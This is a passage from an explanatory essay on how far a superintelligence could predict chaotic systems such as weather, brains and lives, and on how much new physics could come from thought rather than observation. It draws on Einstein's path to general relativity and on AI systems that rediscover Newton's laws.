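According to the formula for the horizon, each further tenfold improvement should extend it by another five days, without limit. In the atmosphere, such improvements probably add less time, because the smallest errors grow fastest. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), describe this error growth in three stages. Tiny errors grow quickly in storm clouds, and within 6 to 12 hours the predicted clouds bear no relation to the real ones. The errors then spread outwards through waves in the air, and after about two weeks they reach the largest weather patterns on the planet.

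The meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed in 1969 how there could be an absolute limit on how far ahead a system can be predicted. Suppose the first halving of the initial error extends the forecast by five days, the second by three, and each later one by 60% of the gain before it. The total gain will never exceed 12.5 days, however good the instruments become. Researchers often reserve the term "butterfly effect" for this kind of absolute limit. Selz and Craig report an estimate that the effect starts to dominate once initial errors fall to about a tenth of their present size.

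Work with AI weather models has challenged the two-week limit. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used GraphCast, a model trained on decades of weather records. They ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, and calculated which small changes to the starting conditions would have made it more accurate. They repeated this many times for each of 732 starting times in 2020. The adjusted starting conditions reduced the error ten days ahead by 86% on average. For 61 of the dates, they fitted the forecasts to 32 days of weather, and these forecasts passed the usual test of usefulness for 27.5 days.

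| Estimate | Days ahead |
|---|---|
| Useful forecasts at present (Zhang and colleagues) | About 10 |
| With a tenfold smaller initial error (Zhang and colleagues) | Up to 15 |
| Earlier simulations from nearly identical starts (reviewed by Vonich and Hakim) | 17, or over 20 in the tropics |
| Averages of many forecasts (reviewed by Vonich and Hakim) | About 23 |
| GraphCast with starts fitted to the later weather (Vonich and Hakim) | 27.5 |

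Nobody could have made the last kind of forecast at the time, because finding the right starting conditions required knowing the later weather. Vonich and Hakim presented their result as proof that such conditions exist. Their changes to the starting conditions were about as large as ordinary measurement errors, so the adjusted conditions might have been closer to the true state of the atmosphere. They suggested that errors in small features may have little effect on large features.

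There are good reasons to doubt this. The same adjusted starting conditions reduced another AI model's error four days ahead by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. That model, Pangu-Weather, could not use all of the adjusted data, which explains some of the difference. But the adjustments also seem to have compensated for GraphCast's own flaws.

A year later, Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, kept the starting conditions fixed and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit the known weather. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% when they adjusted the starting conditions. Adjusting the model separately for each day reduced the error by 87%. Since quite different changes can fit the weather equally well, a good fit does not show that the adjusted starting conditions were the true ones.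 Vonich and Hakim now say they are less sure that their 30-day forecasts are evidence of a longer predictability limit.

GraphCast may also be unsuitable for measuring the limit. Selz and Craig gave six AI weather models starting errors a thousand times smaller than today's. In a detailed physical simulation, such errors grow very quickly at first. Some of the AI models showed no such growth, and in others it came from numerical noise, which sometimes disappeared when the same model ran on a different kind of processor. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) found that four models designed to produce a range of possible forecasts also reproduced the rapid early growth poorly. If small errors grow too slowly in a model, the model will make the atmosphere seem predictable for longer than it is.

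Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the missing growth to training data that leave out small, fast processes. They tested this on a toy model of the atmosphere with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones, training 12 neural networks of the same design on data with different levels of detail. The networks trained on the least detailed data forecast the slow variables well but had no butterfly effect. Those trained on complete data reproduced something like the butterfly effect, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

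The weather model Pangu-Weather, which comes in several versions, showed a similar pattern. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the one-hour version did so for only two. This comparison is less clear, because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps and so has more chances to add its own errors.

An AI can forecast large weather patterns better by learning the average effect of small ones than by tracking each one. Few experts expected this to work so well. An earlier estimate was that forecasting from past weather alone would require 10^30 years of records, but today's models need only about 40. The estimate assumed a method that searches the records for a day almost identical to today, so the limit came from that method rather than from the atmosphere.

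The evidence for a limit on how far ahead daily weather can be forecast is still strong, because it comes from simulations of the physics as well as theory. Two to three weeks is a reasonable estimate for large weather patterns, and the limit for individual thunderstorms is much shorter. A superintelligence with better instruments might extend today's forecasts by a week or so, but probably not by months.

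### Chaos in the brain

If brains are chaotic too, no agent could fully predict what a person will do. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), a companion to Heninger and Johnson's essay, reviews the evidence from single cells upwards.

- **Single neurons.** Experiments on several animals have found both regular and chaotic firing, and the standard equations for a nerve cell can produce either.
- **Small networks.** In one group of connected neurons from guinea pigs, uncertainty doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds.
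- **Sense organs.** The retina responds in the same way to each flash of a slowly flashing light. Above nine flashes a second, only every second response is the same, and above 12 only every fourth. Above 15 the responses become chaotic, and people describe the light as flickering.
- **The whole brain.** Researchers disagree about whether normal electrical activity, recorded from the scalp, is chaotic or merely noisy. During an epileptic seizure it is clearly chaotic, and uncertainty doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

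At the rate measured in seizures, a thousandfold better measurement of the brain would extend a prediction by three to five seconds.

Chaos may be useful to the brain. In rabbits, activity in the part of the brain that processes smells is normally chaotic but settles into a regular rhythm when the animal encounters a familiar smell. RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) describes an analysis suggesting that brains use chaos to estimate probabilities.

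None of this shows that atomic uncertainty regularly changes what people do. Many neurons take part in a decision, and their irregularities might average out, as the motions of gas molecules average out into a steady pressure. AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody has traced an unbroken chain of chaos from atoms to behaviour, though it thinks such a chain is likely in at least some parts of the brain. It still concludes that completely predicting or controlling a brain is impossible. Predicting every word a person will say next week probably is impossible, but much of what people do is easy to predict, such as which language they will speak or whether they will go to work on Monday.

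Heninger and Johnson also suggest that chaos could make it far harder, or even impossible, to simulate a brain on an ordinary computer. If a neuron amplifies the motions of its molecules, a simplified model of the neuron will soon become inaccurate. This is a problem for a simulation that must match one person's future exactly. A simulation that only had to think as well as that person might use random numbers for the unpredictable details, just as a climate simulation can be realistic without reproducing next month's storms.

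### Predicting lives and world events

Researchers have also tested how well data about people predict their lives. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams used data on 4,242 American families to predict six outcomes when the child was 15. The teams had almost 13,000 variables about each family, collected from the child's birth to age nine. They could see the real outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers scored their predictions on outcomes they had not seen.

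A score of 0 meant predictions no better than guessing the average for everyone, and a score of 1 meant perfect prediction. The best scores were around 0.2 for the child's school grades and for the family's material hardship, which means the typical error was about 11% smaller than with the average guess. The best scores were only about 0.05 for the child's perseverance, eviction from the home, a parent losing a job and a parent taking job training. The best entries, many of which used machine learning, were only slightly better than a simple statistical model with four variables.

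The low scores do not prove that lives are chaotic. A few thousand families is a small sample for finding patterns among 13,000 variables, and surveys miss much that affects a child, such as a new friend or a good teacher. The most recent data were also collected six years before the outcomes. An agent that could read a family's messages and bank records would have far more information, but nobody has measured how much better its predictions would be.

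AI systems have been catching up with the best human forecasters at predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark in which people and AI models estimate the probabilities of possible future events. Each forecast is scored by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.081 and the best AI model 0.101. The institute projected from the trend that AI would match superforecasters around November 2026.

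Even if an AI matched or beat human forecasters, we would not know how accurate forecasts can get. Suppose that, for some set of questions, the best possible use of all the evidence gives each event a 10% chance. A perfect forecaster would say 10% every time and get an average Brier score of 0.09. Some of the superforecasters' remaining error must be unavoidable in this way, but nobody knows how much.

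Forecasts about people can also change what happens. *The Structure of Opacity* notes that a published market forecast can move the market, and a political forecast can affect turnout. A forecaster can try to allow for this, or keep the forecast secret. But AI Impacts expects that any pattern discovered in financial markets will tend to disappear as people trade on it.

### Predicting averages instead of paths

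An agent often does not need to know exactly what will happen. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will probably be warmer than January. An insurer can price fire cover without knowing which houses will burn. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable, and that a superintelligence might be better than people at finding them.

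An agent can't always predict even the long-term statistics of a chaotic system. In some systems the statistics change unpredictably. Others have several possible long-term patterns, and a small difference at the start determines which one the system follows. Past prices, for example, may be a poor guide to a market after a war or a new technology has changed how it works. An agent could still prepare for several possibilities, but it would have to spend resources on preparations that turned out to be unnecessary.

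### Steering instead of predicting

An agent that can act on a system does not have to predict it far ahead. Suppose the drifting buoy has a satellite receiver and a motor that corrects its course once a day. The error doubles in a day, so a receiver accurate to 500 metres is enough to keep the buoy within a kilometre of its target for years. Without the motor, predicting the buoy's position a year ahead to within a kilometre would require knowing its starting position to about 10^-107 metres, which is physically impossible.

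Chaos can even make steering easier, because a small push grows in the same way as a small error. In the 1980s NASA engineers used small rocket burns and repeated passes by the moon to send a satellite built for another purpose to a comet. They needed to predict the effect of each manoeuvre only until the next chance to correct the satellite's course.

Heninger's pinball example also shows how to do well without long predictions. He observes that professional players avoid the chaotic part of the board by catching the ball with the flippers and aiming it at ramps that score points and bring it back. He treats this as evidence of a ceiling on skill, since the players cannot master the chaos. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* replied that control usually looks like this, and that only a fool would choose a situation that demands genius when an easier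 one gives the same result. Both are right, but about different tasks. It may be impossible to keep the ball between the discs for 30 bounces, but a player can outscore everyone else without doing that.

AI Impacts explains that to steer a chaotic system, an agent must be able to influence the things the chaos amplifies, and must do so before the errors grow too large. Controlling the world's weather in detail would therefore mean monitoring and nudging clouds all over the planet every few hours. Controlling a chaotic brain in detail could mean making microscopic changes inside it more than once a second. Influencing what a person decides is much easier, since it does not require control over every neuron.

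The agent also needs a chance to make corrections. An artillery crew has to estimate the wind before firing because it can't steer an ordinary shell in flight, while a guided missile can adjust its course until it hits. A plan that has to work the first time, without feedback, depends much more on prediction than one the agent can revise every day.

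## What the history of science shows about thought and experiment

Forecasting and steering both rely on known laws. Finding a new law takes observations and an idea that explains them, and past discoveries give some evidence about which of the two scientists usually have to wait for. If they have mostly waited for ideas, a superintelligence could discover a great deal by thinking about existing data, but if they have mostly waited for observations, it would often have to build new instruments first.

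### Einstein's route to general relativity

General relativity is the standard example of how far thought can go with little data. The historian of science John Norton describes step by step how Albert Einstein worked towards the theory from 1907 to 1915.

In 1907 Einstein was a patent clerk writing a review of his special theory of relativity. That theory doesn't allow instant action at a distance, but in Newton's theory gravity acts instantly. Physicists could easily add a delay to Newton's theory, but Einstein noticed that in the adjusted versions a body moving sideways would fall slightly more slowly than one dropped from rest. The difference was too small to measure, and other physicists ignored it. It bothered Einstein because it broke Galileo's rule that all bodies fall at the same rate.

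The rule holds because two quantities happen to be equal. A body's inertial mass measures how much it resists acceleration, and its gravitational mass measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. Newton's pendulum experiments showed that the two agree to about one part in a thousand. In *LLMs can’t jump*, Zahavy (2026), who doubts that today's language models could make a leap like Einstein's, writes that Loránd Eötvös later confirmed the equality to one part in a billion.

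Einstein decided that the equality of inertial and gravitational mass could not be an accident. He imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating steadily through empty space. Anything the physicist drops falls to the floor at the same rate, whatever its mass, just as it would under gravity. Einstein's *equivalence principle* treats the two situations as physically the same. It follows that gravity bends light, because a light ray crossing the accelerating box seems to curve downwards. It also follows that clocks lower in a gravitational field run slower. Einstein predicted the bending of light in 1907, but he didn't realise until 1911 that astronomers could test it during a solar eclipse.

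Another thought experiment led Einstein to geometry. On a rapidly spinning disc, rulers laid along the rim shrink in the direction of motion, so more of them fit round it, while the number that fit across the disc stays the same. The circumference is then more than π times the diameter, which is impossible in ordinary geometry. Einstein did not know the mathematics of curved spaces, so in 1912 he asked his friend Marcel Grossmann for help. Grossmann went to the library and found the methods they needed in a 1901 review article.

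Einstein and Grossmann came very close to the equations of general relativity almost at once. Janssen and Renn report in *Untying the Knot* that Einstein wrote the correct equations in his notebook about three years before he published them. He and Grossmann rejected the equations because they did not seem to reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. Their mistake was to assume that space around the sun is flat. In 1913 they published a draft theory with different, incorrect equations.

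Einstein could check his draft theory against Mercury's orbit. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts slowly from one orbit to the next. The pull of the other planets accounts for about 530 arcseconds of this shift per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), but astronomers observed roughly 43 more. According to Janssen and Renn's *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (2021), Einstein and Michele Besso first got about 1,800 arcseconds from the draft theory, because they used a mass for the sun that was ten times too large. With the error corrected, the theory gave 18, less than half of what they needed. Einstein kept the theory and did not mention the result.

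In 1915 Einstein found that his draft theory of gravity also failed to treat rotation as he wanted, as Besso had warned him two years earlier. He returned to the approach he had abandoned and published four papers in four weeks. The third, on 18 November, accounted for all 43 arcseconds per century of the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit, and the fourth gave the final equations.

General relativity predicted that starlight grazing the sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, about the width of a small coin seen from 2.4 kilometres away. If gravity acted on light but space were flat, the bending would be half as large. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020), in *The 1919 Eclipse Results That Verified General Relativity and Their Later Detractors*, recount that attempts in 1912, 1914 and 1918 to measure the bending produced no published results. In May 1919 two British teams took three telescopes to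 Brazil and the island of Principe. They photographed stars near the eclipsed sun and compared the pictures with photographs of the same stars at night. Two sets of pictures supported Einstein's prediction, and the astronomers discarded the third as defective.

### How much evidence Einstein needed

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Einstein's Speed* argues that Einstein made unusually good use of very little evidence. Einstein had almost no data that conflicted with Newton except Mercury's orbit, and Yudkowsky believes he used that only to check the finished theory. To find the theory, Einstein studied the laws physicists already had, worked out what such laws tend to be like, and looked for a law of gravity of the same kind. Yudkowsky imagines another Earth where physicists spend decades adding corrections to Newton's theory before they find the simple equations behind them, and then insist that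 nobody could have found those equations from Mercury alone.

The historical record contradicts some of Yudkowsky's account. Janssen and Renn, in "History: Einstein was no lone genius" (2015), note that Einstein was already hoping to explain Mercury's 43 arcseconds in 1907. His 1913 draft theory gave a figure of 18, which he later listed among his reasons for giving it up. Yudkowsky also writes that Einstein made no mistakes that required further evidence to correct, but the draft was a serious mistake that Mercury helped to expose. He says the 1919 eclipse measurement favoured Einstein essentially by luck, but Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody reanalysed the photographs and upheld the original result. They traced the doubts to an error in a 1980 study, which had accused the astronomer Arthur Eddington of bias. Daniel Kennefick, in *Not Only Because of Theory* (2007), also found no grounds for that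 charge.

Einstein also depended on other people's work. Bernhard Riemann and others had developed the geometry, Hermann Minkowski had combined energy and momentum into the quantity that acts as the source of gravity, and the astronomer Erwin Freundlich supplied the data on Mercury. Centuries of experiments had shown how closely different bodies match in their rate of fall. An agent that had only three frames of a falling apple would have none of these results.

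Yet Yudkowsky's main point still holds. Einstein corrected his 1913 mistake without any new observations, since astronomers had known about Mercury's extra motion for decades. He had also written down the right equations and failed to recognise them, so better thinking could probably have saved him two or three years. Einstein suggested in 1915 that he and Grossmann would have avoided the mistake if they had let mathematics guide them. Janssen and Renn doubt this, because his work on the flawed draft taught him how to interpret the correct equations. But that work was also thinking, which a superintelligence might have done in days.

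New data might have saved time too. Freundlich travelled to Crimea for the eclipse of August 1914 to measure how much the sun bends starlight, but war broke out and the Russians interned him. Einstein's theory still predicted only half the true bending, so a successful measurement would have contradicted it more than a year before Einstein found the mistake himself.

### When theory leads and when observation leads

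It takes many discoveries to show whether theory or observation usually comes last. In *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery*, Schindler (2025) examined the physics Nobel Prizes from 1972 to 2024 and found 33 awards for discovering a new kind of thing or a new property of one. The observation came first in 19 cases and the theory in 14. The median wait was 38 years for the observation when the theory came first, and one year for an explanation when the observation came first. The means are closer, at 27 and 13 years, because a few explanations took a very long time.

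The cases below show how much the waits and the equipment varied.

| Discovery | What came first | What came later | Wait | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs boson | Prediction, 1964 | Observation, 2012 | 48 years | A particle collider in a 27-kilometre ring |
| Gravitational waves | Prediction, 1916 | Direct detection, 2015 | 99 years | Two detectors with arms 4 kilometres long |
| Superconductivity | Observation, 1911 | Explanation, 1957 | 46 years | A laboratory that could make liquid helium |
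| Quantum of energy | Measurement, autumn 1900 | Explanation, December 1900 | About ten weeks | A heated cavity and an infrared detector |

Physicists predicted the Higgs boson as part of an explanation of why other particles have mass. The theory did not specify how heavy the Higgs would be, so experimenters had to search a wide range of energies, and no earlier collider was powerful enough to find it. More thought could not have replaced the collider that found the particle, although it might have produced a better design sooner.

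Physicists had good evidence for gravitational waves, the ripples in space and time that general relativity predicts, long before they could detect one directly. The first wave they detected changed the length of a four-kilometre arm by about 4×10^-18 metres, a few hundredths of a percent of the width of an atomic nucleus. The earlier evidence came from Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor. *Big and Small* (2010), a survey of discoveries in astronomy, dates their work to 1974–78. They found two dense stars orbiting each other and showed that the orbit was shrinking as it should if the stars were losing energy to gravitational waves. They used the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico, then the world's largest single-dish radio telescope, which was built for other purposes. Observing the right object can sometimes make up for a missing instrument, and a superintelligence might be very good at finding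 such objects.

A measurement can quickly lead to a new idea, as happened with the quantum of energy. In October 1900 Max Planck heard that new measurements of the infrared radiation from a hot cavity disagreed with the accepted formula. He soon found a formula that fitted, and by mid-December he had derived it by assuming that energy comes in fixed packets. Nobody had a reason to assume this until the measurements ruled out the old formula.

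Superconductivity took much longer to explain. In 1911 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes's laboratory in Leiden cooled mercury to about 4 degrees above absolute zero and found that its electrical resistance vanished. Any explanation needed quantum mechanics, which physicists did not develop until the mid-1920s. For another three decades they had the basic equations but could not see how these produced the effect. Experiments in 1950 gave them a new clue by showing that the temperature at which resistance vanishes depends on the mass of the metal's atoms. A superintelligence might have explained superconductivity without that clue, but nobody can tell how much sooner it would have done so.

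Schindler suggests that theory-first discoveries take longer because the experiments are hard to build, while developing the right concept can take few resources. This supports the view that physicists have more often had to wait for observations than for ideas. However, they could have predicted some of what they first found by observation. The big bang theory dates from the 1940s and implied that faint radiation should still fill the universe, but Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson found that radiation by accident in 1965. An agent that had read every paper and followed up the implications might have told astronomers to look for it years earlier.

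New instruments matter in other fields too. *Predictable serendipity* (2026) analyzed more than 750 major scientific discoveries and found that about one in six involved a reported lucky moment. These surprises usually came soon after researchers first used a powerful new tool, as when an improved microscope revealed cells. Other researchers with the same tool could have made the same discovery. A superintelligence would therefore gain a lot from inventing instruments as well as theories, but someone would still have to build the instruments and make observations with them.

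### Claims that something is impossible

Experts have often wrongly predicted that something would never be done. In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke divided these errors into two kinds. Fabius Maximus' blog post *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) reprints much of his argument.

A *failure of nerve* occurs when the relevant facts are available but an expert refuses to accept what follows from them. Clarke's example is the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who claimed to have proved that powered flight was impossible after pioneers such as George Cayley had already worked out the basics of aeronautics. Distinguished scientists also mocked the idea of space travel decades after Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and others had published the equations for it.

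A *failure of imagination* occurs when an expert reasons well from the known facts, but the vital facts are still undiscovered. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that people could never know what the stars are made of. The spectroscope proved him wrong, because each element leaves its own pattern of lines in a star's light. The physicist Ernest Rutherford ridiculed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms. The first nuclear chain reaction started in 1942, five years after he died.

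By this definition, an agent could avoid a failure of nerve just by reasoning better, but would need new facts to avoid a failure of imagination. The historical examples don't fit this distinction neatly. Joseph Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of dark lines in sunlight two decades before Comte wrote, although nobody yet knew that they revealed chemical elements. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, soon after reading a report of Rutherford's dismissal, although Clarke claims that no scientist could have predicted it before the discovery of uranium fission. Szilard saw that if a neutron could split a nucleus and release two more neutrons, the process would keep itself going. He lacked an element that behaved this way, which experimenters found in 1938 and 1939.

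Other prohibitions have held, such as the one against perpetual motion machines, which would do useful work forever without fuel. Inventors have tried for centuries to build one. A popular design is a wheel with hinged weights that swing outwards on one side, so that this side seems heavier. But more of the weights are always on the other side, and the wheel comes to rest. The French Academy of Sciences stopped examining such proposals in 1775. Physicists later explained that these machines fail because energy is conserved, so no machine can put out more energy than it takes in. The second law of thermodynamics also rules out a machine that runs forever by turning the heat of its surroundings into work.

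Clarke describes an imaginary scientist from about 1890 who hears that bringing two lumps of uranium together will release as much energy as ten thousand tons of coal. The scientist calls this nonsense because energy cannot come from nowhere, and because it must come from a chemical reaction, a battery, a spring or some other familiar source. The first reason is correct, and it holds for a nuclear bomb. The products of fission weigh about a tenth of a percent less than the uranium did, and the lost mass accounts for the energy. The second reason is wrong because it assumes that the energy sources known in 1890 were the only ones.

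Most of the people who made the failed claims considered the known methods, found that none would work, and wrongly concluded that no method ever would. Newcomb's case against flight covered known materials and machines, and Comte knew of no way to analyse a star without a sample. The ban on perpetual motion, by contrast, follows from a law that applies to every machine, whatever its design, and physicists have tested that law in engines, chemical reactions and atomic nuclei.

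The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which AI systems refuted in October 2026, was closer to Comte's claim. Researchers believed it largely because they had not found a fast enough algorithm. The halting problem is more like perpetual motion, since Turing's proof covers even programs nobody has written.

Nature also provides a rough check on claims that something is impossible. Birds were already flying when Newcomb doubted that people could build practical flying machines, and the sun was already running on nuclear energy when Rutherford dismissed it as a source of power. Both examples showed that the effect was physically possible, however hard it might be to engineer. Nobody has ever found a natural perpetual motion machine. The lack of a natural example does not prove that something is impossible, however, because nature has not made everything that physics permits.

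Even a general law can fail outside the conditions in which people have tested it. Physicists had expected the laws of nature to stay the same if matter were swapped with antimatter and left with right. In 1964 James Cronin and Val Fitch found that a particle called the kaon breaks this rule in about two decays out of a thousand. Finding the exception required accelerators, and it did not provide a way to violate the conservation of energy. When someone claims that a superintelligence could never do something, it therefore helps to ask whether a well-tested law forbids the result or whether the speaker cannot think of a way to achieve it.

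### What celebrated successes leave out

Clarke concluded that when a distinguished but elderly scientist calls something impossible, "he is very probably wrong". He gives memorable examples but doesn't count how often such scientists were right. People have little reason to retell cases where an expert was right, such as when one said that another perpetual motion machine would not work.

Nobel Prizes are a biased sample for similar reasons. The committee doesn't reward predictions that have failed or haven't yet been tested, so the 38-year median leaves them out. Schindler found only one award for a discovery that nobody had correctly explained at the time, so his one-year median leaves out most unsolved puzzles. Astronomers have seen the gravitational effects of dark matter since the 1930s, for example, and still don't know what it is. The committee may also prefer predictions that were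 hard to test, which would make the typical wait look longer than it is.

Yudkowsky warns of a related bias in stories about genius. People remember whoever reached the truth first, and that person will often have had the least evidence. They mostly forget others who reasoned the same way and were wrong. Gunnar Nordström, for example, had a rival theory of gravity that Einstein took seriously in 1913. It predicted that gravity does not bend light and that Mercury's orbit shifts by 7 arcseconds in the wrong direction.

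The same reasoning can succeed in one case and fail in another. In the 1840s astronomers explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and found Neptune close to the predicted position. They explained Mercury's extra motion in the same way, by proposing a planet near the sun called Vulcan, but they had to search for Vulcan to learn that it does not exist.

Einstein's later career also shows the risk of relying largely on mathematical simplicity. He spent much of his last thirty years trying to unite gravity and electromagnetism in one theory and never succeeded. His attempts left out the two nuclear forces, which experimenters were investigating during the same years.

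## Tests of AI systems searching for physical laws

Researchers have built programs that look for physical laws in measurements, and several have found the right ones. Researchers can control what information these programs receive, whereas they cannot rerun the history of physics with less data. A success is weaker evidence that a program can discover laws if its designers supplied much of the answer.

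### Rediscovering the laws of motion

In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University reported a program that found laws of mechanics in recordings of pendulums and of weights on springs. It looked for quantities that, like energy, stay constant while everything else changes. It started with random formulas made from arithmetic, sines and cosines, then repeatedly kept those that fitted the recordings best and altered and combined them to make new ones.

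Some formulas are constant however the pendulum moves. For example, sin²x + cos²x always equals 1. To exclude these, Schmidt and Lipson required each formula to predict how one measured quantity changes when another does. Suppose a weight on a spring has position x and velocity v, and the program tries v² + 4x². If this is constant, v must change by −4x/v for each unit of change in x, which the program can check against the recording. sin²x + cos²x makes no such prediction.

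The hardest case was a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, which can move chaotically. The program took 30 to 40 hours on 32 processors to find the formula for the double pendulum's energy, or seven to eight hours if it started with terms it had found in simpler systems.

Schmidt and Lipson had done much of the work beforehand. Tracking software turned the pictures into angles, so the program never had to discover that a pendulum has an angle. The moving parts were heavy enough that air resistance mattered little. The choice of variables also largely determined which law the program found. It found the shape of the path from positions alone, energy laws when velocities were included, and equations of motion when accelerations were included. Some people took the result as support for Yudkowsky's claim about the falling apple, but Yudkowsky disagreed and considered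 it mostly a rigged demonstration. The program was still faster than a person, who might have needed years to find the same formulas by hand.

In *Rediscovering Orbital Mechanics with Machine Learning*, Pablo Lemos and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on 30 years of positions for the sun, the planets and their large moons. The network calculated a force between each pair of bodies, added up the forces on each body and divided by its mass to get its acceleration. It had to learn both the masses and how the force depends on distance. A second program then searched for a short formula that matched the network's forces, and found Newton's law of gravity.

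Lemos and colleagues built into the network the laws that force equals mass times acceleration and that two bodies pull on each other equally, so it did not have to discover them. They also assumed that the law of gravity is the same in every place and direction. The network mainly had to find the masses and the formula for the force. Its data were also much cleaner than Newton's. The positions came from a NASA service that calculates them by fitting a physical model, which already includes gravity, to astronomers' observations.

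### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

A general-purpose network without Newton's other laws built in may not find the law of gravity at all. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict planets' positions in simulated solar systems. The network was about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and trained on up to 20 billion tokens. Its predictions were very accurate.

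Accurate predictions do not show that the model had learned Newton's law. Before Newton was born, Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets because he knew that planets move in ellipses. But his ellipses describe only orbits, while Newton's law also applies to a falling apple.

Vafa and colleagues therefore tested how the model extrapolates from a little new information by training it slightly further on a different task, such as predicting the force on a planet. If the model already represented the planets in terms of masses and distances, a few examples should have been enough for it to predict the remaining forces correctly. It should predict the same force for two planets of the same mass at the same distance from the same sun, even if their orbits look quite different.

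The model failed this test. When Vafa and colleagues used a formula-finding program to describe the forces it predicted, they got a nonsensical law that changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The model seems to have learned many separate rules of thumb that work for orbits instead of one law that explains them. Vafa and colleagues also found that models that do better on this kind of test do better when retrained for new tasks that depend on the same underlying rules.

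Unlike Solomonoff induction, which favours the shortest program that fits the data, ordinary training does not guarantee that a neural network will find a short rule such as Newton's law if a complicated one predicts equally well.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) investigates why the model failed and finds that three changes were enough to make a transformer learn something like Newton's law.

- **Positions as numbers.** The original model treated each position as a symbol from a fixed list, like a word, so it had to learn which positions are close together. The new one works with continuous coordinates.
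- **Noisy training data.** A model that predicts many steps ahead feeds its own small errors back into itself. Training on slightly wrong positions makes it better at coping with them.
- **A short memory.** The new model can look back only at the last few positions.

With only the first two changes, the transformer learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. It had a long stretch of each orbit to look at, so fitting a curve was an easy way to continue it. The third change made that impossible. For short time steps, a planet's next position is roughly

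2 × (present position) − (previous position) + acceleration × (time step)²

A model that is given only two positions has to compute the acceleration, which requires the force. The transformer trained this way developed internal quantities that matched Newton's forces.

So the original failure did not come from a fixed limit of transformers. The assumption behind the third change, that the future depends only on the recent past, is much weaker than the laws Lemos and colleagues supplied. But the researchers knew which law they wanted the model to find and could adjust the training until it did. Someone looking for an unknown law could try several such restrictions, but would need another way to tell which had worked, such as testing predictions about a new kind of experiment.

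### Systems that define their own concepts

All these programs received quantities that people already knew to be useful, such as position and angle. Newton also needed concepts that nobody had measured directly, such as mass and force. Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025) built AI-Newton, a system that tries to define such concepts itself.

AI-Newton works through 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and orbiting bodies, with some noise in the measurements. When it finds a quantity that is constant or depends only on a particular object, it names it and can use it in later formulas. For example, it can record how far each ball stretches a hanging spring, which serves as a measure of the ball's mass. AI-Newton then tries to extend laws from one experiment to others, adding terms where they fail. It recovered Newton's second law, the conservation of energy and the law of gravitation.

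This is closer to what scientists do, but people still chose the experiments and divided the world into balls and springs. They also chose the operations the system could use to form concepts, so it could form only concepts that those operations could build.

| System | What people supplied | What the machine found |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Lipson | Angles and velocities, a search for constant quantities | Formulas for energy and motion |
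| Lemos and colleagues | Calculated positions, Newton's second and third laws | The law of gravity and the masses |
| Vafa and colleagues | Simulated orbits and a standard transformer | Accurate orbits, but no sensible force law |
| *From Kepler to Newton* | Orbits, continuous coordinates, noise and a short memory | Internal quantities that match Newton's forces |
| AI-Newton | 46 experiments and rules for forming concepts | Concepts such as mass, and the main laws of mechanics |

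In every row, the right answer was in the textbooks, which is a particular problem for language models because they may simply remember it. Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this with NewtonBench, 324 tasks in simulated worlds with altered versions of familiar laws. Gravity might weaken with a different power of distance, for example, so a model that recited Newton's law would be wrong. The model chooses its own experiments and proposes a formula. The best models of 2025 found many of the laws, but did much worse when the systems were complicated or the measurements noisy. AI has improved a lot since then, so those scores probably underestimate current models, but noise is a problem for any method, and in a real laboratory the researcher also has to find its source.

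### Training a model on texts from before Einstein

Another way to keep a model from remembering the answer is to train it only on texts that predate the discovery. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model on human knowledge up to a date such as 1911 and seeing whether it can arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

The cut-off date determines how much of the theory a model would have to find for itself. By 1911 Einstein had already published the equivalence principle and concluded from it that gravity bends light, so a model with that cut-off would still have to find the curved geometry and the final equations. With a cut-off of 1906 it would also have to find the equivalence principle, and with a cut-off of 1904 it would need to find special relativity as well.

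Later knowledge is hard to keep out of these tests. Digital copies of old books often have modern introductions or wrong dates, and a few sentences about curved spacetime could reveal the answer. The people who question the model also know general relativity, and if they ask whether gravity might be a kind of geometry, they have already done much of the searching for it.

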